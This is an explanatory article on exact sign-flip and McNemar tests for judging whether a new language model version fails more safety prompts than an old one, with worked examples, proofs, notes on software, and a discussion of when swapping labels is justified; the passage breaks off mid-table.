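# Exact randomization tests for comparing the safety of two model versions on small benchmarks

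## What is being compared, and why may the usual error bars mislead?

An exact randomization test, also called a permutation test, is a statistical method for judging whether the gap between two sets of results is bigger than chance would readily produce. It is appealing because its error rate holds at any sample size if certain conditions are met. A developer might use it after updating a language model. Suppose the developer runs the old and new versions on the same few hundred safety prompts, has the answers graded, and finds that the new version gave more unsafe ones. The new version may be less safe, or the gap may be due to chance.

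*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16 percent of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Papers that do report them usually attach a standard error to each score and interpret it with the normal (bell-shaped) curve. This works well with thousands of questions, but less well with a few hundred prompts and a handful of failures.

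### Two versions, one set of items

Suppose a benchmark has 300 items, each a single test prompt or task. Both model versions answer every item once. A grader, which may be a person but is often a program or another model, marks each response as safe or as a failure. Each item then falls into one of four cells, depending on how the two responses were marked.

| | New version safe | New version fails | Total |
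|---|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 282 | 12 | 294 |
| Old version fails | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 285 | 15 | 300 |

The old version fails on 6 items, or 2 percent, and the new version on 15, or 5 percent. The gap is 3 percentage points. On 285 items the two versions did equally well or equally badly, and those items do not favour either one. The other 15 are discordant items, on which exactly one version fails: 12 count against the new version and 3 against the old. (The new version's 15 failures are a different fifteen, since they include the 3 items on which both versions fail.)

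A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is roughly that the two versions are equally prone to fail. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a gap at least as large as the observed one in either direction. In this example, it is the chance that two equally safe versions would differ by 3 points or more. People often misread it as the probability that the versions are equally safe. Before seeing the data, the developer picks a threshold called the level, commonly 5 percent, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, which in practice means holding back or retraining a version that was no worse than its predecessor. If the p-values are right, a test at the 5 percent level produces a false positive at most 5 percent of the time when the versions are equally safe.

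### Three sources of chance

Two equally safe versions can score differently for three reasons. The first is the choice of items. Another 300 prompts of the same kind might have included fewer that the new version fails. The second is response sampling. A language model usually draws each piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so the same version may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next. The third is grading. A person or a model may score the same response differently on a second reading, though a fixed program will not. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also treats prompt wording as a separate source of variation, but it is fixed here because both versions get the same wording.

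The evidence so far on the relative size of these sources comes from outside safety. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models on shared questions and found that response sampling typically added more noise to the paired difference than the choice of questions did. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and Wang leaves open whether the pattern holds for other evaluations. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) drew fresh responses from three models and separately re-ran the graders. The variance from fresh responses was between 1.6 and 3.1 times the variance from re-grading. Its graders were a panel of three strong models, and a single grader might well be noisier. These figures also measure only random scatter. A grader that consistently marks one version more harshly adds little scatter but can distort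 the comparison far more.

Which sources of variation matter depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. If the developer claims only that the new version is more likely to fail on these 300 prompts, the items are fixed, and only response sampling and grading matter. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) treats this case formally. Each item has its own probability of success, and a statistical guarantee about the benchmark should hold with those probabilities fixed. If the developer claims that the new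 version fails more often on prompts of this kind, the choice of items matters too.

In the extreme case where each version always gives the same answer to a given prompt and the grader is a fixed program, running the benchmark again would reproduce the table exactly. The 3-point gap on these 300 items then needs no error bar, but the gap in the wider population is still uncertain because a different 300 items could have given a different result.

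Developers of safety tests will mostly want the wider claim, since users will send prompts other than the 300 in the test. That claim assumes that the items are something like a random draw from the population in question, but people who write safety prompts rarely choose them that way.

### The standard recipe

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made that assumption explicit and built a whole framework on it. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. The score on item *i* is then

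s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the score the model would get on that item on average, and ε_i is the random departure from it in one particular response. The average score over *n* independent items has variance

(Var(x) + E[σ_i²]) / n

Var(x) reflects the choice of items, and E[σ_i²], the average variance of the ε_i, reflects response sampling and any randomness in grading. With one response per item, the analyst cannot separate the two terms but does not need to, because the spread of the observed scores includes both. The usual standard error therefore includes both too. NIST finds it valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, where it should exclude the variance from choosing items.

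When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends analyzing the difference between their results on each one. In the running example, the difference is +1 on the 12 questions where only the new version fails, −1 on the 3 where only the old one fails, and 0 on the other 285.

1. The differences add up to 9, so their mean is 9/300 = 0.03, or 3 points.
2. The squared deviations from that mean add up to 15 − 300 × 0.03² = 14.73. Dividing by 299 gives a variance of about 0.0493.
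3. The standard error is the square root of 0.0493/300, which is about 0.0128, or 1.28 points.
4. The gap is 3/1.28, or about 2.34 standard errors. A normal curve has about 1.9 percent of its area at least that far from the centre, counting both tails, so p is about 0.019.

The corresponding 95 percent confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors to each side, runs from about 0.5 to 5.5 points. Treating the two failure rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts would give a standard error of 1.50 points and a p-value of about 0.045. Pairing lowers the standard error because the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts. Both fail on 3 prompts, compared with about 0.3 expected if their failures were unrelated.

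Everything up to the fourth step is arithmetic, but turning 2.34 into a probability relies on the normal approximation. Under the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws with finite variance follows a nearly normal curve, whatever the distribution of the individual draws. The theorem doesn't specify how many draws are enough. Miller applies it to evaluations with "a large number of questions", and Wang considers it safe to use with more than 100.

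### Why 300 items can be too few

When failures are rare, the usual error bars can mislead even with hundreds of items, because their accuracy depends on the number of failures. If a version's true failure rate is 2 percent, 300 items will yield 6 failures on average. The distribution of that count is skewed, since the count can't fall below zero but can rise well above 6. The analyst also estimates the standard error from the same few failures. If a sample happens to contain too few, the estimated rate will be too low and the error bar too short, so the interval can miss the true rate.

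Suppose a version with a true failure rate of 2 percent fails on only 2 of the 300 items. The usual 95 percent interval then runs from −0.3 to 1.6 percent, which includes impossible negative rates and misses the true one. Two or fewer failures, which put the whole interval below the true rate, happen about 6.0 percent of the time. Counts high enough to put the whole interval above it happen only 0.8 percent of the time. Each kind of miss should happen 2.5 percent of the time. The interval still contains the true rate about 93 percent of the time, but most of the misses make the model look safer than it is.

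At a true rate of 1 percent, coverage drops to about 80 percent. At 0.98 percent it is back to 94 percent, because the interval computed from a single failure now just includes the true rate. Statisticians have long known about this behaviour. Chen (2008), in *Coverage Probability of Wald Interval for Binomial Parameters*, cites earlier work that found the interval's coverage "surprisingly poor".

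Rules of thumb for when to use the normal approximation disagree. The traditional one, which *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) quotes from two earlier works, requires at least 5 expected successes and 5 expected failures, or 10 of each in a stricter form. Judged by observed failures, both versions in the running example meet the first threshold, but only the new version, with 15 failures to the old version's 6, meets the stricter one. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021) considers errors on each side of the interval separately and proposes more than 40 of each, which would take over 2,000 items for a version that fails 2 percent of the time. For paired comparisons, the relevant count is the number of discordant items. One convention, followed for instance in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*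 (2026), is to abandon the normal approximation below 25 discordant pairs, and the running example has 15.

### What simulations show

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied directly to Miller's recommendations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem). They argue that error bars of this kind are usually too small on small benchmarks. They tested this on simulated data, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 values of a model's true accuracy, uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each value generated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then built intervals for each of the 80,000 sets by several methods and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy.

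With 100 questions and a single model, nominal 95 percent intervals from the normal approximation contained the true value 92.5 percent of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, also contained it too rarely. The Wilson interval, which does not collapse near 0 and 100 percent, did well, as did simple Bayesian intervals.

The authors then simulated two models answering the same questions. They drew each model's true accuracy from a uniform distribution, made the two models' answers correlated, usually positively, and compared methods for computing intervals for the difference in accuracy. When there were few questions, the intervals from all the non-Bayesian methods contained the true difference much less often than their nominal rate.

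This is good evidence against routinely using the normal approximation on a benchmark of 30 questions, but less direct evidence about comparing two model versions on 300 safety prompts. The simulations stop at 100 questions, and accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1 are seldom as extreme as 98 percent. Also, a test at the 5 percent level rejects "no difference" exactly when the 95 percent interval excludes zero, so its false-positive rate depends on how the interval behaves when the two models are equal. Bowyer and colleagues simulated equal models separately, with fixed accuracies, and found that the paired normal interval and the Bayesian one covered about equally well. The Bayesian method's advantage appeared when the models differed.

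Later simulations also make it less clear which method should replace the usual error bars. In Arawjo's simulations with 15 to 100 items, Bonett and Price's simple adjustment of the normal interval had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. Bootstrap intervals for paired pass-or-fail data still fell short of their nominal coverage at 100 items.

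For the running example, the exact p-value can be calculated without simulation. It is about 0.035, whereas the normal approximation gave 0.019. The difference is still significant at the 0.05 level, but the evidence is weaker than the approximation suggested. With a slightly different table, the two methods would disagree at that level. If one more item had gone against the old version, making the split 12 to 4, the normal approximation would give 0.044 and the exact test 0.077. With only four discordant items, all against the new version, the gap is also 2.01 standard errors, so the normal approximation again gives 0.044. But if the versions are equally safe, each discordant item is like a fair coin toss, and four tosses all land the same way with probability 1/8, so the exact p-value is 0.125.

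Across many benchmarks these errors partly cancel. If each of 300 items independently has a 5 percent chance of being discordant, and each discordant item is equally likely to count against either version, the normal test at the 5 percent level produces false positives a little under 5 percent of the time. But the developer has only one table, and the test's false-positive rate depends on how many discordant items that table contains. The rate is 3.5 percent with 15 discordant items and 7.7 percent with 16.

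## How does the test work, and what does it guarantee?

The test computes the exact p-value of 0.035 in the running example by counting, without using a normal curve. If the two versions behave alike, swapping the labels "old" and "new" on an item's two scores gives a result that was just as likely as the one the developer got. The test goes through every combination of swaps and counts how many give a gap at least as large as the real one.

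The idea goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025), in *Randomization Inference*, retell his 1935 example of a colleague who claimed to know whether the milk or the tea had been poured first. Fisher prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and presents them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so a colleague who is only guessing sorts them all correctly with probability 1/70, and the same method gives an exact probability for any number of cups.

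### The procedure

When two model versions have answered the same items, the test has four steps.

1. On each item *i*, subtract the old version's score from the new version's to get a difference d_i. If higher scores mean more harm, a positive difference counts against the new version.
2. Compute a statistic, which is one number that summarizes the gap. The usual choice is the total, T = d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n. (The mean gives the same p-value, since it is only the total divided by *n*.) A two-sided test uses the absolute value, |T|.
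3. Recompute the statistic under every pattern of sign flips. In each pattern, every difference either keeps its sign or reverses it, and reversing it is the same as swapping the two versions' scores on that item. With *n* items there are 2^n patterns, including the one that flips nothing.
4. The p-value is the share of patterns whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one.

This is the sign-flip test. It keeps each score with its own prompt, so a prompt that elicits unsafe responses from both versions does so in every pattern of sign flips, and differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out.

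### A small example by hand

Suppose a grader scores harm from 0 to 5 and the two versions answer ten prompts. Their scores are equal on four prompts, and on the other six the differences are 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, which add up to 11.

Ten items have 2^10 = 1,024 sign patterns, but flipping the sign of a zero difference changes nothing. Each of the 2^6 = 64 sign patterns for the six nonzero differences therefore appears 16 times, so dropping the zeros doesn't change the p-value.

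If all six signs are positive, the total is 13. Turning a difference negative lowers the total by twice its size, so a total of 11 or more allows at most a single 1 to be negative. Three patterns qualify: the one with no negatives, and the two in which one of the 1s is negative. Their mirror images give totals of −11 or below. The two-sided p-value is therefore 6/64, or about 0.094. The full count looks like this:

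| Absolute total | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patterns | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

A one-sided test, which counts only totals of +11 or more, gives a p-value of 3/64, or 0.047. That is below the usual 5 percent threshold, so the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test affects whether the result counts as significant. The developer has to make that choice before seeing the scores, because picking the direction afterwards doubles the false-positive rate.

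The p-value also depends on the choice of statistic. The developer could ignore the sizes of the differences and count items, five against the new version and one against the old. Then 14 of the 64 patterns are at least as lopsided, and p is 0.22. Both tests are valid. The total gives a smaller p-value here because the one item that favours the new version does so by a single point. But the guarantee covers only one statistic fixed in advance, so it doesn't hold if the developer tries several and reports the smallest p-value.

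### The invariance condition and Hoeffding's theorem

The counting argument rests on one condition, which Ritzwoller and colleagues call the "randomization hypothesis". The null hypothesis must imply that flipping signs leaves the probability distribution of the data unchanged. Write D_i for the difference on item *i*, considered as a random quantity before anyone runs the models. Then for every choice of signs ε_1, …, ε_n, each +1 or −1,

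(ε_1 D_1, …, ε_n D_n) must have the same joint distribution as (D_1, …, D_n).

This holds if the items are independent and the two versions' scores on each item are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the version labels leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A difference of +3 on a given item is then as likely as a difference of −3. The items can differ from each other, so both versions might fail one prompt 1 percent of the time and another 60 percent of the time. The distribution of scores can have any shape. Whether a developer who randomized nothing can assume exchangeability is a separate question.

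Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1952 that, if the condition holds, a suitably built sign-flip test has a false-positive rate of exactly α, the chosen level, at any sample size.

The observed data and all the versions of it that sign flips can produce form a family of M = 2^n arrangements. Under the null hypothesis, each arrangement was equally likely to be the one the developer observed. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the observed arrangement is among the most extreme share α of the family, so the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis is α. Because this is true within every family, it is also true overall.

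In symbols, let φ(x) be the probability that the test rejects when the data are *x*, and let gx be the data after flip pattern *g*. The marking rule ensures that, whatever the data,

Σ_g φ(gx) = Mα.

Now put the random data X in place of *x* and take expectations of both sides:

Σ_g E[φ(gX)] = Mα.

By the invariance condition, gX has the same distribution as X, so all M terms on the left equal E[φ(X)]. Hence M · E[φ(X)] = Mα, and the false-positive rate E[φ(X)] equals α. The proof does not require *n* to be large.

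The test does require the family to be the same whichever of its members the developer observed. Sign flips meet this requirement because applying one flip pattern after another gives a third flip pattern, and applying the same pattern twice restores the original signs. These properties make the set of sign flips what mathematicians call a group. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) stresses the importance of the group property and cites published studies that used only "balanced" permutations, which are intuitively appealing but do not form a group and produce too many false positives.

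The same mistake is easy to make with sign flips. Suppose eight items are discordant, seven against the new version and one against the old, and the analyst flips exactly four of the eight each time because that seems fair. Every such flip turns the 7–1 split into 5–3 or 3–5. None of the 70 balanced patterns is as uneven as the observed split, so p seems to be zero, or 1/71 if the analyst also counts the observed arrangement. The correct test flips each item with its own fair coin, which makes all 256 patterns equally likely. Eighteen of them give a split of 7–1 or more uneven in either direction, so p = 18/256 = 0.070.

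### A rate equal to the level, or below it

At a level of 5 percent, the test may mark 3.2 of the 64 patterns, but it can only mark whole patterns. Ties restrict the choice further. In the small example, the two most extreme patterns have an absolute total of 13 and the next four are tied at 11, so marking only the first two falls short of 3.2, and marking the tied four as well exceeds it.

Hoeffding's solution is to reject at random in the tied cases. Let M⁺ be the number of patterns strictly beyond the cut-off and M⁰ the number tied at it. The test always rejects beyond the cut-off, and at the cut-off it rejects with probability

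a = (Mα − M⁺) / M⁰ = (3.2 − 2) / 4 = 0.3.

The rejection probabilities across the family add up to 2 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.2, as the proof requires. The observed total of 11 equals the cut-off, so the developer would draw a random number and reject with probability 0.3.

Hardly anyone would want to hold back a model because of that draw, and a colleague who repeated the analysis on the same data might reach the opposite conclusion. Analysts usually reject only beyond the cut-off, which is equivalent to computing the p-value in step 4 and rejecting when it is at most α. In the small example, this test rejects for 2 of the 64 patterns, so its false-positive rate is 3.1 percent rather than 5 percent.

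Under the null hypothesis, the ordinary p-value satisfies P(p ≤ α) ≤ α. An arrangement has p ≤ α only if at most αM members of its family are at least as extreme as it is, and at most αM members can meet that condition. Some writers, including Hemerik and Goeman, call a test "exact" only if its false positive rate equals α. In the more common usage, which the exact McNemar test's name follows, a test is exact if its false positive rate never exceeds α. Pass-or-fail scores produce so many ties that the rate can be well below α.

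### What the guarantee leaves out

Hoeffding's theorem concerns only false positives, not power, which is the probability of rejecting when the versions really do differ. A procedure that ignored the scores and rejected at random one time in twenty would also have a false-positive rate of exactly 5 percent, but it would be useless because its power would be only 5 percent. Ritzwoller and colleagues note that questions about power and sample size generally need large-sample approximations, even where the invariance condition holds.

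The p-value also does not measure the size of the difference. If 12 items fail only under the new version and 3 fail only under the old one, p = 0.035 whether the benchmark has 300 items or 30,000. The failure rate rises by 3 percentage points on the smaller benchmark but by 0.03 points on the larger one, an increase a developer might reasonably ignore.

The p-value of 0.035 is also not the probability that the versions are equally safe. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, so it can't give the probability of that hypothesis. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 updates, 900 of which leave safety unchanged, and the test detects half of the other 100. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, there would be 45 false positives and 50 true positives. Nearly half of the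 significant results would then be wrong, even though the test kept its false-positive rate at the guaranteed 5 percent.

This misreading is hard to get rid of. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found it in every kind of group the studies covered, including people with substantial training in statistics. The studies used such different questions that the reviewers did not pool them into a single error rate.

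Greenland and colleagues point out that a small p-value counts against the whole set of assumptions behind it, without showing which one is wrong. In a model comparison, a p-value of 0.035 may mean that the new version is less safe. But the signs may also not have been symmetric for a reason unrelated to safety, or the developer may have run the test on five benchmarks and reported only the most striking result.

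### Pass-or-fail scores and the exact McNemar test

When each response is either safe or a failure, every difference is +1, −1 or 0. The zeros again drop out, and randomly flipping the sign of a discordant item is like tossing a fair coin to decide which version it counts against. The sign-flip test then reduces to the exact form of a test that Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 for paired yes-or-no data.

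For the running example the calculation fits on the back of an envelope.

1. There are 15 discordant items, which allow 2^15 = 32,768 equally likely sign patterns.
2. The observed split is 12 to 3. The number of patterns with 3 or fewer items against the old version is 1 + 15 + 105 + 455 = 576.
3. Equally many patterns are as lopsided in the other direction, so p = 2 × 576/32,768 = 0.035.

In general, with *n* discordant items of which the smaller group has *m*,

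p = 2 × Σ C(n, x) / 2^n, summing over x = 0, 1, …, m,

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose *x* items from *n*. If the two groups are equal in size, p is 1.

The coin tosses don't use the 285 items on which the versions agreed, but those items limit the gap between the two failure counts to 15, the number of discordant items.

Many analysts approximate this calculation with the usual McNemar statistic, which is the squared difference between the two discordant counts divided by their sum. They compare it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. Here the statistic is (12 − 3)²/15 = 5.4, which gives p = 0.020, nearly the same as the 0.019 from Miller's error bars. The only substantive difference is that Miller's method measures spread around the observed mean gap, while McNemar's measures it around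 zero, the mean gap under the null hypothesis.

A smooth curve fits small counts badly. A common remedy, the continuity correction, subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring. That gives (9 − 1)²/15 = 4.27 and a p-value of 0.039, slightly above the exact one. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) includes two medical examples in which the p-values fall in the same order. One concerns a lung complication in 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, and the other concerns the response of 161 myeloma patients to a follow-up treatment.

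| Data | Discordant split | Chi-squared, uncorrected | Exact | Chi-squared, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, 300 prompts | 12–3 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| 21 children | 7–1 | 0.034 | 0.070 | 0.077 |
| 161 myeloma patients | 16–6 | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.055 |

In both medical cases the verdict at the 5 percent level depends on the method, and in the second one there were 161 pairs.

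Fagerland and colleagues nonetheless advise against the exact test. They calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size (from 10 to 100 pairs), success probability and correlation. The uncorrected test's rate exceeded 5 percent in 29 percent of these scenarios, but never went above 5.37 percent. The exact test's rate never exceeded 5 percent, but it averaged only 2 percent, which reduces the test's power. They prefer the mid-p test, a less strict variant that doesn't guarantee a rate of 5 percent or less.

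Their average is somewhat unfair to the exact test, as they partly acknowledge, because many of the scenarios have success probabilities close to 0 or 1, where discordant pairs are scarce and hardly any test can reject the null hypothesis. The maximum of 5.37 percent is also lower than the 7.7 percent that the normal approximation produces with 16 discordant items, because Fagerland and colleagues averaged over all possible numbers of discordant pairs. The exact test's guarantee holds for each number separately, which is what a developer with a single table needs. Its false-positive rate is 3.5 percent with 15 discordant items and 2.1 percent with 16.

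### Exact computation for graded scores

A spreadsheet formula can calculate the exact p-value for pass-or-fail scores, but there is no such formula for graded scores. Checking every sign pattern is also impractical, since 300 items have 2^300 patterns, a number with 91 digits. For a long time, most people who compared language systems therefore used a random sample of patterns.

An exact test often doesn't require checking every pattern separately. When scores are whole numbers, many patterns share the same total, so it is enough to count how many patterns lead to each total. Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell (2022), in *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics*, build up those counts one item at a time, a technique called dynamic programming.

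In the small example, the possible totals after the difference of 4 are 4 and −4, with one pattern each. Adding the difference of 3 gives 7, 1, −1 and −7. Adding the first 2 gives eight totals. Adding the second 2 gives sixteen patterns but only ten distinct totals, because some patterns now give the same total. For example, 4 + 3 + 2 − 2 and 4 + 3 − 2 + 2 both equal 7. From here on, the list of totals grows slowly while the number of patterns keeps doubling. After all six differences there are 64 patterns and 14 totals, and we can calculate the p-value from the number of patterns that give each total.

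For 300 items scored from 0 to 5, every total lies between −1,500 and 1,500. Each item requires at most about 6,000 additions, so the whole computation takes fewer than two million, which a laptop can do easily. The work grows in proportion to G × N², where N is the number of items and G is the range of the score. Zmigrod and colleagues also give a faster version that uses the fast Fourier transform. In their tests on simulated output from part-of-speech taggers, it handled 10,000 sentences in about a tenth of a second, ten times faster than drawing 20,000 random patterns.

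The method needs a statistic that is a sum of whole numbers, or a function of such a sum. Scores with half points also work, because doubling every score makes them whole numbers. A median, or a score with many decimal places, is less convenient.

### Random sign flips

Where exact counting is impractical, the developer can draw sign patterns at random. A "hit" is a drawn pattern whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one, and the p-value is

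p = (1 + hits) / (1 + draws).

Both 1s stand for the observed arrangement, which the analyst counts along with the random ones. It is tempting to leave them out, because hits divided by draws is an unbiased estimate of the full p-value. But as Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed, an unbiased estimate of a p-value is not itself a valid p-value. With *m* draws and a statistic that has no ties, rejecting when hits/draws is at most α gives a false-positive rate of

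(⌊mα⌋ + 1) / (m + 1),

where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. At the 5 percent level this is 5.9 percent with 100 draws and 5.1 percent with 1,000, which is hardly alarming. At a strict level it becomes serious. With 100 draws and a level of 0.1 percent, the true rate is about 1 percent, ten times too high, because roughly one run in a hundred has no hits at all and so a p-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth's own field was genomics, where people test 30,000 genes at once. With 1,000 draws for each gene, around 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene made any difference, and no later correction for multiple tests could remove them. The random-draw algorithm that Zmigrod and colleagues print for comparison leaves out the 1s in just this way.

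With the 1s in place, the test is valid for any number of draws. Ritzwoller and colleagues show this by applying one extra random flip pattern to the entire data set, which does not change its distribution under the null hypothesis. After that flip, the observed arrangement is a random member of its family, like the drawn ones. The observed statistic and the *m* recomputed ones are therefore exchangeable, and the observed one is equally likely to rank anywhere among the *m* + 1. The chance that it ranks in the top 5 percent is at most 5 percent. As with the full test, the argument relies on the flips forming a group, which Hemerik and Goeman observe that Phipson and Smyth's proof had left out.

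So even 19 draws give a valid test at the 5 percent level, but the result can change from one set of draws to another. In the running example, where the full p-value is 0.035, a developer who used 99 random draws would get a p-value above 0.05 about 27 percent of the time. With 999 draws this would happen about 1 percent of the time, and with 9,999 practically never. Random draws protect against false positives regardless of the number of draws, but when there are few, a developer who dislikes the result can draw again and may get a different one.

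The draw counts 99, 999 and 9,999 are deliberate, because adding a draw can lower the power of the test, as Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power*. At the 5 percent level, the test allows 49 hits with either 999 or 1,000 draws, so the extra draw only adds another chance of a hit. Power peaks locally where (draws + 1) × α is a whole number. The effect is small. By their bound, going from 999 draws to 1,000 lowers power by less than 0.3 percentage points.

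### What common software does

SciPy, a widely used scientific library for Python, has a general permutation test that adds the 1s and makes 9,999 random draws by default. Unless told otherwise, the test treats the two sets of scores as unrelated samples, so a paired comparison requires the option "samples". The test switches to full enumeration when the requested number of draws is at least 2^n. Requesting 2^300 draws is impossible, but the zeros don't matter, so a developer can supply only the 15 nonzero differences, request 32,768 draws and get the exact answer.

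The SciPy documentation also warns about rounding. Two patterns that should tie can differ in the sixteenth decimal place, and a naive comparison then leaves out some patterns that should count toward the p-value. In the documentation's correlation example, this would lower the p-value from 0.167 to 0.146. SciPy guards against this by treating nearly equal values as ties. Using whole-number totals instead of means avoids the problem entirely.

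Chandrahas (2026) describes *evalci*, a Python package made specifically for language model evaluations, which takes a table of per-item scores and returns a p-value with a confidence interval. Chandrahas checked its permutation test against brute-force enumeration on small inputs, and its McNemar test against an established statistics package, statsmodels. The sign-flip test enumerates every pattern only for 12 items or fewer and samples patterns at random for larger sets. For all 300 items of the running example, it would return a random approximation, although the exact value takes only a moment to compute and is available through the McNemar option.

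At 25 or more discordant items, that option is no longer exact because evalci switches to the continuity-corrected chi-squared test. The difference is small. For 30 discordant items split 21 to 9, the corrected test gives a p-value of 0.045 and the exact test gives 0.043. Still, there is little reason to accept the approximation, since the binomial sum is just as quick for 30 items as for 15, and statsmodels uses it by default for any number of discordant items.

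## What justifies swapping the labels if nobody randomized anything?

The sign-flip test assumes that every swap of the labels "old" and "new" is equally likely under the null hypothesis. An experimenter can make that true by tossing a coin for each item. A developer who runs both versions on all 300 prompts without randomizing needs some other reason to believe it.

### The shuffled cups

The probability of 1/70 in the tea-tasting experiment comes entirely from Fisher's shuffling. Suppose the colleague tastes no difference and always names the first four cups as the ones with milk first. Only one of the 70 equally likely orders makes that answer right. The same holds for any other way of guessing, even if the colleague goes by which cups are hotter or stronger. There are 4 × 4 = 16 orders in which the colleague would get exactly one cup of each kind wrong, so the probability of doing at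 least that well is 17/70, or 0.24.

If Fisher had instead laid out the cups in an order that felt random to him, the figure of 1/70 would depend on an assumption about how he ordered the cups and how his colleague guessed. He might have avoided putting three cups of the same kind in a row, and a colleague who expected that could have guessed better than chance.

*Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) treats randomization tests and permutation tests as two different classes. In a randomization test, the experimenter assigned the treatments by chance, and the null distribution comes from the known probability of each assignment. In a permutation test, the analyst assumes that the data are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, whether or not anyone assigned treatments.

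Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *What is a randomization test?*, agree that the difference matters but use different terms for it. They use "randomization" for what justifies a test and "permutation" for how the analyst computes it, so one test can be both. They call any test without physical randomization a "quasi-randomization test". The usual comparison of two model versions is a permutation test under either set of terms, and Zhang and Zhao would also call it a quasi-randomization test.

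Many statisticians follow neither convention. Hemerik (2023), in *On the term "randomization test"*, traces the term back to 1937 and finds that some authors still use it narrowly, others very broadly, and others as a synonym for "permutation test". Ritzwoller and colleagues use it broadly, so their "randomization hypothesis" can hold where nobody has randomized anything. Even Fisher was not entirely consistent. In 1935 he called physical randomization necessary for any significance test to be valid, but a year later he described a permutation test comparing Englishmen with Frenchmen.

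The justification for swapping the labels can change the p-value as well as the name of the test. Zhang and Zhao reanalyzed part of an Australian trial in which six hospital wards lost their weekend allied health services, one ward a month in random order, to see whether patients then stayed longer. Shuffling the order of the wards gave a p-value of 0.083 for the simple difference in average (log-transformed) stay. Shuffling the months in which patients arrived, or the wards they stayed in, gave p-values that round to zero at four decimal places. But nobody had randomized the months or the patients' wards. Stays were growing longer during the trial, and the wards had different specialties, so there was little reason to think patients from different months or wards were exchangeable. The services may still have mattered, since the randomization test gave a p-value of 0.004 when the statistic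 adjusted for ward and 0.007 when it adjusted for ward and month. The six wards have only 720 possible orders, so that test could not have given a p-value below 1/720, or about 0.0014.

### Two versions and no coin

Comparing two model versions resembles an example from Ritzwoller and colleagues, in which a researcher records an outcome for each household before and after a policy change. Nobody randomized the order of the measurements, so they justify the sign flips by assuming that the changes in outcome would be symmetric around zero if the policy had no effect.

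Developers can defend that assumption a little better when comparing language models. Suppose the two versions behave identically on a prompt, each response is a fresh random draw, and the developer generates and grades both responses under the same conditions. The two grades are then independent draws from one distribution, and therefore exchangeable. But the null hypothesis includes only the first of these three assumptions, so the developer has to justify the other two.

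Current practice relies on this argument, usually without stating it. The null hypothesis of the sign-flip test in Chandrahas's software is that the two models are exchangeable on each item. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents configure deployment environments, states the assumption explicitly, but for 14 families of related tasks rather than for single tasks. Its comparison of Gemini 3.6 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave a p-value of 0.0015, because only 24 of the 16,384 sign patterns produced a gap at least as large as the observed one. This is strong evidence that the labels are not exchangeable, but it is strong evidence of a difference between the models only if nothing else made the labels unexchangeable.

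Pairing does not justify swapping the labels, because it cancels differences between prompts but not differences between runs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) paired its comparisons by task, among other things, with less than an hour between runs, but still warns that pairing "cannot remove drift common to a period". It adds that repeating the comparison in reverse order, which it did not do, would have reduced the problem.

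### What an evaluator can randomize

The developer can randomly assign the time, server and grader for each response, even though which version is new is fixed. Suppose each prompt has two time slots, and a coin toss for each prompt decides which version gets the earlier one. If the versions behave identically, the result in each slot does not depend on which version filled it, so swapping the labels gives the data that would have been recorded had the coin landed the other way. The sign-flip test is then a randomization test in the strict sense, and its p-value is valid even if the service produced more failures in the afternoon.

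| What chance decides | Rival explanation that it deals with | What the developer must still assume |
|---|---|---|
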